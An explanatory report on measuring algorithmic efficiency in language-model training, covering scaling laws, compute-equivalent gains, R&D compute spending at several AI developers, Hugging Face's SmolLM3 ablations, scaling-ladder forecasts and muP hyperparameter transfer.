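# Small-scale experiments and efficiency gains in AI training

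## Training recipes, compute and how an efficiency gain is measured

Large language models learn by predicting text. A developer feeds a neural network a very large body of writing, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, so that its next predictions are slightly better. More computation generally yields a better model, but the largest runs now cost so much that a developer can rarely afford to repeat one. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that because the biggest models are usually trained only once, the developer has to estimate the best settings beforehand. Most of the evidence for those estimates comes from training many small models, which costs less, and extrapolating the results to larger ones.

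The reliability of small-scale experiments is still unsettled. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) opens with the complaint that the approach promised cheap experiments and, six years later, has yet to fully deliver them. This matters partly because a change that lets a small model reach the same quality with half the computation might, if the gain holds at full size, halve the cost of the final run or produce a better model for the same money.

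### What a recipe contains

A training recipe is everything a developer decides about training apart from the amount of computation. It includes the architecture, which is how the network's layers fit together, and the optimizer, which is the rule that turns prediction errors into parameter changes. Nearly all current language models use some version of an architecture called the transformer. The recipe also includes hyperparameters, which are settings the developer fixes in advance, such as the learning rate (how large each parameter change is) and the batch size (how much text the model processes between changes). It also includes a schedule for raising and lowering the learning rate over the run.

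The training recipe also includes the data. Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, treat the model and the data as separate halves of the recipe, and their examples illustrate how much both have changed. For the model, they go from OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to the open model OLMo-2 in 2025, which has a different optimizer setup, different activation functions and a different way of encoding word order. For the data, they start with OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) from web pages that Reddit users had linked and upvoted. They end with UltraFineWeb, a far larger corpus whose makers trained a classifier to pick out text likely to improve a model.

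Training begins with pretraining, traditionally by far the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict general text. Post-training then makes the model useful through fine-tuning on smaller curated datasets and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) puts typical fine-tuning costs below 1% of the original training cost, but that figure predates the large reinforcement learning runs of the past two years. Most of the careful measurement still concerns pretraining, because it has a measure of progress that changes smoothly.

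Models are compared by their loss on text they have not seen. Loss is the average, over all tokens in the text, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. A loss of 2.5 corresponds to a perplexity of about 12 (e to the power 2.5), which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. Losses can be compared only when they are measured on the same dataset, with the text cut into tokens in the same way. Patel and Han trained on different corpora and so could not compare losses. They instead scored their models on ten fairly easy benchmarks and accepted noisier results. When the pretraining data stays fixed, loss is a better guide. Lourie and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities, even if their architectures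 differ.

### What a run costs

Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP: single additions or multiplications. For a standard transformer a simple approximation does well:

C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to make each prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. In a mixture-of-experts model, which splits parts of the network into many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token, N has to count the parameters in use and leave out the idle ones.

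A larger model also needs more training data. Researchers disagreed for years over how fast the two should grow together. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the rule of thumb from Hoffmann and colleagues' work as about 20 tokens per parameter. With D = 20N, the formula C = 6ND becomes C = 120N², so compute grows with the square of model size.

Small experiments save so much compute because training compute grows with the square of model size when the number of tokens grows in proportion. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰) = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Cutting both by a factor of ten, to 100 million parameters and 2 billion tokens, reduces this to 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a hundredth as much. Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their rule, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The compute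 for that one run could train 490,000 of the 100-million-parameter models.

### The scaling law

A small run is only informative if loss changes with size in some regular way. It does, at least over the ranges that people have tested, and the standard description is the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to more than 400 runs:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

E is the irreducible loss, which no model could remove because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on a finite amount of data. A, B, a and b are fitted constants. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. With these values, the formula gives the following losses for four model sizes, each trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

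| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Parameter term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2 billion | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 0.77 | 1.02 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.35 | 0.54 | 2.58 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.16 | 0.28 | 2.13 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

The first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.91 and the second by 0.45. If the developer always splits compute optimally between parameters and data, the two penalty terms combine into one and the law becomes L = E + K/Cᵍ, where g = ab/(a + b), here about 0.15. A plot of L − E against compute, with logarithmic scales on both axes, is then a straight line with slope −g.

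The law's constants are specific to one recipe and one dataset. Estimates of E alone range from 1.68 to 2.01 in the studies that Gundlach and colleagues collect. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) points out that the law's form is also limited, because it suits plentiful data that the model sees once. It cannot represent overfitting, and it treats the tenth reading of a document as new text.

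### Compute-equivalent gain

Suppose a new recipe lowers the loss of a 1-billion-parameter model from 2.58 to 2.50. The size of this improvement is hard to judge from the loss alone, so researchers convert it into compute. Davidson and colleagues define the compute-equivalent gain of an improvement as the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same result without it. Gundlach and colleagues express this gain as a function of training compute. If f is the gain of a new recipe over an old one, training with the new recipe on C/f(C) FLOP matches training with the old recipe on C FLOP.

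If an old recipe reaches a loss of 2.58 with 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP and a new one reaches the same loss with 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the efficiency gain is f(1.2 × 10²⁰) = 3. Equivalently, the new run has an effective compute of 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is its actual compute multiplied by the gain over the reference recipe (here, the old one). In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculate effective compute from effective parameters and effective data. In their model, both grow exponentially with the calendar year even if the actual number of parameters and amount of data stay the same.

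Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the company fitted a scaling law to a series of small models and found that its rebuilt pretraining recipe can reach the same capabilities as its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. The figure combines the effects of changes to architecture, optimization and data, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

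The size of a gain also depends on what one measures. Davidson and colleagues estimated that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model fine-tuned to follow instructions, had a gain of more than 3,900 for following instructions, more than 130 on some other language tasks, and no gain on many others. Pretraining studies therefore usually measure only loss.

### Gains that stay constant and gains that grow

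Sometimes f is nearly the same at every scale. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies in which Muon, a recent optimizer, was about 40% more compute-efficient than the standard AdamW at every scale tested (a gain of about 1.4), provided the experimenters scaled Muon's hyperparameters correctly. On the logarithmic plot, the two recipes form parallel lines and the horizontal distance between them is the gain, so one good measurement at any size would be enough to determine it.

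Other changes alter the slope. Chen and colleagues tried model growth, which adds layers partway through training. Its gain over a standard transformer was 1.55 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 1.8 at 1.2 × 10²¹. From their fitted curves, they project a gain of 2.7 at 10²⁵ FLOP, almost four orders of magnitude beyond their largest run. Gundlach and colleagues found a much bigger difference between the transformer and the LSTM, the recurrent network it displaced. Their fitted exponents are 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss 3.4 above the irreducible floor, and 29 times less to reach 2.5 above it. When both recipes follow straight lines of different slope on a log-log plot, the gain grows as C to the power 1 − (old exponent/new exponent), where C is the old recipe's compute. With these exponents, the gain nearly doubles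 for every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

For example, one hypothetical recipe might have a constant gain of 2, while another has a gain of 2 at 10¹⁸ FLOP that doubles with every hundredfold increase in compute.

| Old recipe's compute (FLOP) | Constant gain | Compute needed | Growing gain | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 2 | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 2 | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| 10²⁰ | 2 | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 4 | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ |
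| 10²² | 2 | 5 × 10²¹ | 8 | 1.25 × 10²¹ |
| 10²⁴ | 2 | 5 × 10²³ | 16 | 6.25 × 10²² |

Two designs can show the same gain over a baseline at 10¹⁸ FLOP even if one of them would show no gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP and a loss below that. *ArchSpace* (2026), a system for recording architecture experiments, therefore compares each new design with its baseline at five budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP and fits a curve to each design's results.

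Whether a change gives a fixed gain or one that varies with compute is an empirical question, and researchers can disagree about the answer. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts models as a fixed gain of about 2, based on earlier literature. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models and found a gain that rises with compute, to more than 7 at 10²² FLOP for a favourable design. They then trained a mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters and an ordinary model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model performed slightly better with about a seventh of the compute. This is one direct comparison at one fairly large scale, but it suggests that a fixed gain of 2 is too low for well-designed mixture-of-experts models.

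When a gain grows with compute, no single rate describes how much more efficient training becomes each year. Suppose four years separate the old recipe in the table from the one with the growing gain. Someone who trains at 10¹⁸ FLOP will correctly calculate progress of 19% a year (1.19⁴ ≈ 2), while someone who trains at 10²⁴ FLOP will correctly calculate a doubling every year (2⁴ = 16). Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes the same point with a more extreme example, an algorithm that improves efficiency by a factor of 2 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 1,000 at 10²⁵.

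A second problem is that the measured gain can rise without any new research. Suppose that research stops after those four years, while developers keep the new recipe and raise their training compute by a factor of 4.1 a year, the historical rate that Gundlach and colleagues use. The measured gain over the old recipe would keep rising by about 28% a year. Gundlach and colleagues show the effect with real architectures. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers improves by about 63% a year against an LSTM and by 0% against an ordinary transformer, given their flat factor of 2. An annual rate therefore needs to be stated with a compute level and a reference recipe. In a February 2026 newsletter for the research group Epoch AI, Anson Ho concedes that earlier estimates, some of them Ho's own, mostly left this out.

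### Other kinds of efficiency

Compute-equivalent gain measures the compute used in training, not the compute used to run the finished model (inference). Training a model less efficiently can reduce the compute needed for inference. With the constants above, a model of 250 million parameters can match the predicted loss of the 1-billion model in the first table, but it needs about 122 billion tokens and 50% more training compute. Each token it later produces takes about a quarter as much compute, which can easily make the extra training worthwhile for a company with many users. Patel and Han estimate that, for this reason, some frontier models are trained on up to 100 times more data than the training optimum. They also note that their training multipliers don't count improvements aimed at inference, such as the memory-saving form of attention in Meta's Llama 3.

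The money and time a training run takes are separate measures from its FLOP count. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second needs about 83 hours for the 1-billion-parameter run and 50 minutes for the 100-million-parameter one. A cheaper chip lowers the bill and a faster one shortens the run, but neither changes the FLOP count. Software such as FlashAttention, which organises the attention calculation around the chip's memory, also saves time and energy without removing operations.

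Patel and Han suspect that the measure also undervalues much of the work on model design. They think that work contributed mainly by making very large runs possible, since at scale gradients explode, memory runs out and training collapses. If the old recipe fails at 10²⁵ FLOP, no amount of extra compute will let it match the new one at that scale, so the compute-equivalent gain has no finite value.

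## What spending records and researchers say about experiments before a large run

A single small experiment costs very little compared with the large run it informs, but developers run many experiments, and some aren't small. The quoted cost of a model usually covers only the final training run, the run or chain of runs that produced the released version. For example, DeepSeek's 2024 figure of $5.6 million for training its V3 model excluded earlier research and ablations (experiments that change or remove one component of a recipe and measure the effect).

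Few companies disclose enough for anyone to estimate how much of their research and development (R&D) compute spending goes to work other than final training runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated this share for OpenAI and two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. At each company, final runs accounted for less than a quarter of R&D compute spending.

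| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

### How the estimates work

The OpenAI total comes from documents that the company shared with investors in September 2024 and that journalists later saw. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years" in the accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the research bill $2 billion. It added the two items together because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates training from research. If the research bill was $1 billion, final runs' share of the total rises to 12%.

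GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the $480 million. Epoch AI had better evidence about the chips OpenAI used than about the model's FLOP count, so it estimated the cost by multiplying the number of chips (40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100s) by the training time (90 to 165 days) and the price ($1.50 to $3 per chip-hour). Using the geometric mean of each range gives about $390 million. At the top of all three ranges, GPT-4.5 would have cost $1.2 billion, and final runs would still have made up only about a quarter of R&D compute.

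MiniMax and Z.ai joined the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and had to publish their R&D compute spending. It was the largest expense at both companies: Epoch AI's breakdown implies 45% of MiniMax's expenses in the first nine months of 2025 and 59% of Z.ai's in the first half. Both companies also publish most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate the FLOP in each final run and convert it to dollars:

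cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that a run achieves in practice. Denain and Wu assumed H800 chips, 15% to 35% utilization for pretraining, and prices of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP at 25% utilization takes 1.1 million chip-hours and costs about $2.2 million at $2 per chip-hour. The estimate falls to $1.2 million with the highest utilization and lowest price, and rises to $5.6 million with the lowest utilization and highest price. Reinforcement learning has lower utilization because the model spends much of the time generating its own attempts. Denain and Wu give 5% to 20% for it in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix, so the estimated cost of that stage could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

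They also had to match models to spending. A company pays for compute months before it releases the resulting model, so they compared each period's spending with the models released one quarter later.

MiniMax's share of spending on final runs depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02, whose final run may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%. That is probably too low, since the total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on video research. Z.ai's total counts fees to outside compute providers but omits machines the company owns. Including those machines would push its share below 12.3%.

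The other 77% to 90% of the spending covered more than testing recipes. It also paid for generating synthetic training data, for basic research and for models that the companies never released, and nobody outside the companies knows the proportions. The dollar figures also overstate how much computation this other work involved, because chips sit idle between experiments, when jobs crash and while researchers debug, whereas a final run keeps its hardware busy. If OpenAI's other R&D ran at half the utilization of its final runs, the final runs would account for 17.5% of the FLOP, nearly double their share of the dollars.

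### Filings from late 2026

The OpenAI figures are from 2024, which is old for this industry. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, 2026 to take the company public, shows a much larger budget. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Serving customers took $2.38 billion of this, and training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the third quarter alone at nearly $10 billion. But Anthropic manages its compute as a single pool and doesn't disclose the split between training and research, so there is no final-run figure with which to repeat the OpenAI estimate.

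In December, an Anthropic co-founder said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, as reported in ITHome's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. As a rough check, 10²⁶ FLOP on H100-class chips would cost about $225 million at 25% utilization and $2 per chip-hour. Anthropic would have had to train 13 models of that size in six months to spend half of the $5.93 billion. This fits the older pattern but doesn't establish it. A few models could have been much larger, Anthropic uses several kinds of chip, and the same FLOP would cost $1.1 billion if most of a run were reinforcement learning at 5% utilization.

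Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has a newer split for OpenAI, but between R&D and serving users. Each accounted for roughly half in 2025, and the R&D share was higher in 2024. Better data may come, since Anthropic proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) to report regularly on how it allocates compute. One early figure, from Soni's Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, is that about 6% of the compute for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. This figure divides research by purpose, so it doesn't help separate experiments from final runs.

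### From an idea to a large run

Researchers describe the work before a large run as a series of increasingly expensive tests. No leading company has published its whole procedure, but researchers' accounts share the same outline. They first test an idea on a tiny model, where a run takes a few hours or days. If it helps there, they train a ladder of models, meaning the same recipe at several sizes, and check whether the benefit holds, grows or fades. They then combine the changes that pass these tests and try the new recipe at the largest size they can afford before starting the final run.

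The following numbers are invented, but they show where the money goes in such a programme.

| Stage | Runs | Compute per run, as a share of the final run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny models | 100 | 0.01% | 1% |
| Lower rungs of the ladder | 20 | 0.1% | 2% |
| Upper rungs | 5 | 1% | 5% |
| Rehearsal | 1 | 10% | 10% |

The hundred tiny runs cost almost nothing, and the single rehearsal takes more than half of the testing budget. The whole programme adds 18% to the cost of the final run. In 2024, OpenAI spent more than nine times the cost of its final runs on everything else, enough for about fifty such programmes. So the company must have run many more large experiments than this, spent a lot on other things, or, quite likely, both.

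Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher whose podcast remarks appear in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, explained why companies experiment before betting on a large run: "You want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing". Ted Moskovitz, who leads Anthropic's Science of Scaling team, says in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* (2026) that his team weighs an experiment's cost against how useful it is likely to be for improving Claude, and passes useful results to the people who decide on big training runs. He stresses that controlled experiments are hard to run on these systems because so many variables change at once, and that researchers need to know what they can't conclude from a given result.

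Alex Paino, who led the machine learning side of GPT-4.5's pretraining, described the later stages of testing in OpenAI's recorded discussion *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* (2025). Planning began about two years before the release, when the team knew that a large new cluster was coming. The team did several large "de-risking" runs, starting from a configuration close to GPT-4's, which it knew to work, and adding new features. Paino's main worry was that many changes look good at small scale but stop helping at large scale, so the team checked whether each gain persisted as the models grew. These checks require larger, more expensive runs because a tiny run can't show whether a gain will shrink as compute increases.

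Experiments also compete with the final run for chips. Josh You, interviewed by Transformer, estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have used around half of them for three months. Josh You called this "pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI also needed the chips for users and experiments. By contrast, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thinks that xAI tried to "brute force" its way to a result with Grok 4, which had a very large pretraining run but was not markedly better than smaller rivals. Some observers blame a shortage of algorithmic improvements, but that is a guess about one company, and outsiders can't see which experiments xAI ran.

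The compute needed to develop individual innovations has been rising too. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the FLOP used to develop each one. Among those that needed significant resources, the requirement doubled every year. But Barnett estimates that researchers limited to eight H100s could have developed half of the 36. Companies still need to see those innovations work at scale before they will use them in a large run.

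### What the SmolLM3 team tested

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, published an unusually complete account of one such programme in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025). The account covers SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model that the company trained on 11 trillion tokens, using about 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

The team ran more than 100 ablations. For some of them it trained the full 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, which takes less than 1% of the final run's compute. The playbook's worked examples use a smaller model with the architecture of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, trained on 45 billion tokens. One such run needs eight H100s for about a day and a half, and roughly a six-hundredth of the compute of the final run. These are some of the architecture and stability changes that the team tried on the smaller model:

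| Change | Result | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped-query attention: several attention heads share stored data, which saves memory | About as good as standard attention with up to 8 heads sharing, worse with 16 | Yes, with 4 |
| Tied embeddings: the same parameters convert tokens to vectors at the input and back at the output | A 1.2-billion-parameter model did about as well as an untied one with 1.46 billion | Yes |
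| No positional encoding in every fourth layer | No loss on short texts; intended to help with long ones | Yes |
| Masking between unrelated documents in the same training sequence | No difference on short texts; useful for later training on long ones | Yes |
| No weight decay (a pull towards zero) on embeddings | Little difference | Yes |
| Z-loss, a penalty that stops output values from growing too large | No benefit, and it slowed training | No |

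Hardly any of the changes the team kept made the model better at predicting text. The team adopted them because they saved memory or parameters, prepared the model for long documents or made training more stable, and it ran ablations to confirm that they did no harm. By the usual measure, the changes had a compute-equivalent gain close to 1 at this scale.

Hugging Face also published the bill. GPU-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran.

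| Work | GPU-hours | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining ablations | 69,120 | 16% |
| Mid-training ablations (for the stage between pretraining and post-training) | 46,080 | 11% |
| Restart and debugging | 46,080 | 11% |
| Final pretraining run | 276,480 | 63% |

About 1 trillion tokens into the main run, the team noticed that SmolLM3 was scoring worse than it should have, given its smaller predecessor's scores at the same point. The cause was a bug in tensor parallelism, a technique that splits each layer across several chips. Every chip was using the same random seed, so the pieces of a layer started with matching numbers instead of independent ones. The architecture and data had passed their tests, but the 1-billion-parameter ablations fitted on one chip and didn't use tensor parallelism, so they couldn't have exposed the bug. The team fixed it and restarted the run from the beginning.

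In Hugging Face's table, ablations and debugging together cost 58% as much as the final run. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison et al., 2025) found a similar ratio for models from Ai2, a nonprofit that also publishes its training data and code. Developing those models had about 50% of the environmental impact of training them. Both figures are far below OpenAI's ratio of more than nine to one. Part of the difference is that Hugging Face's table leaves out post-training and the company's earlier work on datasets, which a company-wide R&D budget would include. A team working well behind the frontier may also have less to find out for itself.

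### Whether followers can skip the experiments

The argument is that the leading company pays to explore many directions, most of which fail. Its competitors then read the papers, hire its staff, study its models' behaviour or train on the models' outputs, which lets them go more or less directly to a recipe that works. Even a bare announcement helps them. Daniel Selsam, a colleague of Paino's, said in the GPT-4.5 discussion that merely knowing something is possible is a huge cheat code. If this is right, followers should spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs than the leader does.

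MiniMax's share of 22.6%, compared with OpenAI's 9.6%, fits the prediction. Anthropic's accusation that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models suggests a plausible mechanism. But Z.ai was just as much a follower, and its 12.3% is close to OpenAI's share. Denain and Wu conclude that three data points with wide error bars can't settle the matter. The case for MiniMax weakens further if its video models, such as Hailuo 02, are excluded. Its share then drops to about the same level as Z.ai's, and neither follower looks very different from OpenAI.

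The ratio is a poor test anyway, because a follower can save on both experiments and final runs. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on R&D compute outside its final runs, 41 times as much as MiniMax (about $109 million) and 24 times as much as Z.ai (about $189 million). Its final runs cost 15 times as much as MiniMax's and 18 times as much as Z.ai's. Both followers therefore saved more, relative to OpenAI, on the rest of their R&D compute than on final runs, though for Z.ai the difference is well within the error. A better test would compare how much experimentation it takes to reach a given capability first with how much it takes to reach it second, but no company has published those figures.

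Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that copying other developers' models saves some work but leaves much still to do. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release, and several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, in some cases with several times less training compute. These teams still needed time to work out which details mattered. Training on a stronger model's outputs can save more work. About 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability into smaller models, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. But a company that wants broad reasoning ability will probably still have to build its own reinforcement learning environments, run the training itself, and do the testing that both require.

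SmolLM3's team had about as much help as a follower can get. Grouped-query attention, tied embeddings and the other changes in the table all came from published work, often with results attached. The team still tested them again, since a change that works with one model, dataset and training length may not work with another. The published work saved the team the cost of inventing these changes and of trying the many ideas that other researchers had already discarded. The team still had to pay for the ablations, and for a bug that it could not have learned about from any paper.

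## How small runs are used to predict large ones

The SmolLM3 team's ablations were enough to check that a change did no harm. To estimate how much a change will help at a much larger size, a developer has to fit a curve to the results of a scaling ladder.

### Building a scaling ladder

The developer first picks a few compute budgets and trains models of several sizes at each one. Hoffmann and colleagues used nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. At each budget, smaller models are trained on more tokens and larger ones on fewer, so that all of them use the same compute. Plotting final loss against model size then gives a U-shaped curve, because loss is higher when a model is too small or too large for the amount of text it was trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a parabola to each curve and took its lowest point as the best model size for that budget.

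At least the learning rate and batch size also need to be tuned separately at each scale. A badly tuned model has a higher loss than its recipe can achieve. If the small models are tuned worse than the large ones, the fitted curve is too steep and the forecast too optimistic. According to Lourie and colleagues, poor tuning can completely hide a scaling law at small scales.

The developer then fits L = E + K/Cᵍ to the best loss at each budget and checks the fit on a larger run that was left out of it. *ArchSpace* freezes its fitted coefficients before training models beyond its top budget of 10²⁰ FLOP. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, made the same kind of check with a 901-million-parameter model that used about three times the compute of their top budget. The model's loss of 2.943 was in line with the trend.

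To compare two recipes, the developer builds a ladder for each and reads both curves at the target size. Suppose the fits are as follows, with C in units of 10²⁰ FLOP (the numbers are invented):

old recipe: L = 1.7 + 1.00/C^0.15

new recipe: L = 1.7 + 0.97/C^0.16

| Compute (FLOP) | Old recipe's loss | New recipe's loss | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 3.70 | 3.73 | 0.9 |
| 10¹⁹ | 3.11 | 3.10 | 1.05 |
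| 10²⁰ | 2.70 | 2.67 | 1.2 |
| 10²⁴ (extrapolated) | 1.95 | 1.92 | 2.2 |

A developer who tested only at 10¹⁸ FLOP would have rejected the new recipe. But the projected gain of 2.2 is sensitive to small changes in the recipe's exponent. If the true exponent were 0.155, the recipe's losses on the ladder would change by less than 0.05, but the gain at 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to 1.6. The loss curve is also nearly flat at 10²⁴ FLOP, so a 1% error in forecast loss there corresponds to an error of about a factor of 1.7 in compute.

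Forecasts tend to get less accurate as the gap in compute between the small runs and the large one widens. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found this when it fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to small runs. Accuracy also depends on which small runs are used. If they all get 20 tokens per parameter, model size and data always grow together, and the fit can't separate their effects on the loss. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) found that such runs give a poor forecast for a model with a different ratio. This is a practical problem because developers often train far past 20 tokens per parameter.

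### The GPT-4 forecast

The best-known demonstration of the method is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI couldn't tune a model of that size directly, so it worked on making its training methods behave predictably across sizes. It then fitted a power law with an irreducible loss term to the final losses of models trained with the same methods and at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the main run began, and without using any of its early results, OpenAI very accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code excluded from the training data.

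OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of Python programming exercises, using models with up to a thousandth of the compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems because small models almost never solve hard problems, which leaves no trend to extend. It sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate. Most of the forecasts were good, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. On another task, Hindsight Neglect, larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

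This was a strict test, since OpenAI made its prediction before it knew the result. But the company published a chart of the loss forecast without a figure for the error, and it withheld the model's size, compute and data, so outsiders can't repeat the test. The forecast shows that OpenAI could predict how its chosen recipe would perform at full size, which is useful for noticing when a run has gone wrong. Because it covered only that recipe, it isn't evidence that OpenAI could have used small runs to rank two competing recipes correctly.

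Marin, a project that publishes its models and experiments, provides a more open forecast. Its model page *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* reports that the project registered a prediction for a run of 10²³ FLOP with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens. The prediction used 300 times less compute than the run and came within 0.2% of the final loss. For the invented old recipe above, a 0.2% error in loss at 10²⁴ FLOP is equivalent to a difference of about 10% in compute. That is accurate enough to detect a recipe that halves the compute needed, but not one that saves 5%.

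### Why the best learning rate changes with size

The target model also needs good settings, which the developer has to find on small models and transfer to the large one by some rule. Researchers call this hyperparameter transfer. Copying the settings unchanged often fails. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues trained simple image classifiers with layers 256 to 8,192 units wide, and the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten across that range.

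A tiny network shows why. It has one input x, n hidden units and one output:

f(x) = (v₁u₁ + v₂u₂ + … + vₙuₙ) x

Under the ordinary parametrization (the rule that sets initial weights and learning rates for each width), the u's start out with a typical size of 1 and the v's with a typical size of 1/√n. Their signs are random, so most of the products cancel and the sum stays around 1 however wide the network is. Then training begins. With a learning rate of 1, the first step adds θu₁ to v₁, θu₂ to v₂ and so on, where θ depends on the prediction error. The output now contains a new term:

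θ(u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ²) ≈ θn

Squares are never negative, so nothing cancels. The term is about 256θ in a network 256 units wide and 8,192θ in one 8,192 units wide, so a step that suits the narrow network is 32 times too large for the wide one.

Lowering the learning rate everywhere would stop the blow-up but cause another problem. The embeddings, which turn each token into a list of numbers, change by the same amount per step at any width. With a much lower learning rate they would hardly learn. Yang and colleagues' solution, maximal update parametrization (muP), gives each kind of layer its own rule, so that every part of the network changes at a similar pace at any width. For the Adam family of optimizers, these are the adjustments when a model becomes four times wider:

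| Setting | Ordinary parametrization | muP |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate of the embeddings | Same | Same |
| Learning rate of the hidden layers | Same | Divided by 4 |
| Learning rate of the output layer | Same | Divided by 4 |
| Initial variance of the output weights | Divided by 4 | Divided by 16 |
| Scaling of attention scores, if each attention head is also four times wider | Divided by 2 | Divided by 4 |

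The developer tunes one base learning rate on a narrow model, and these rules convert it for the wide one.

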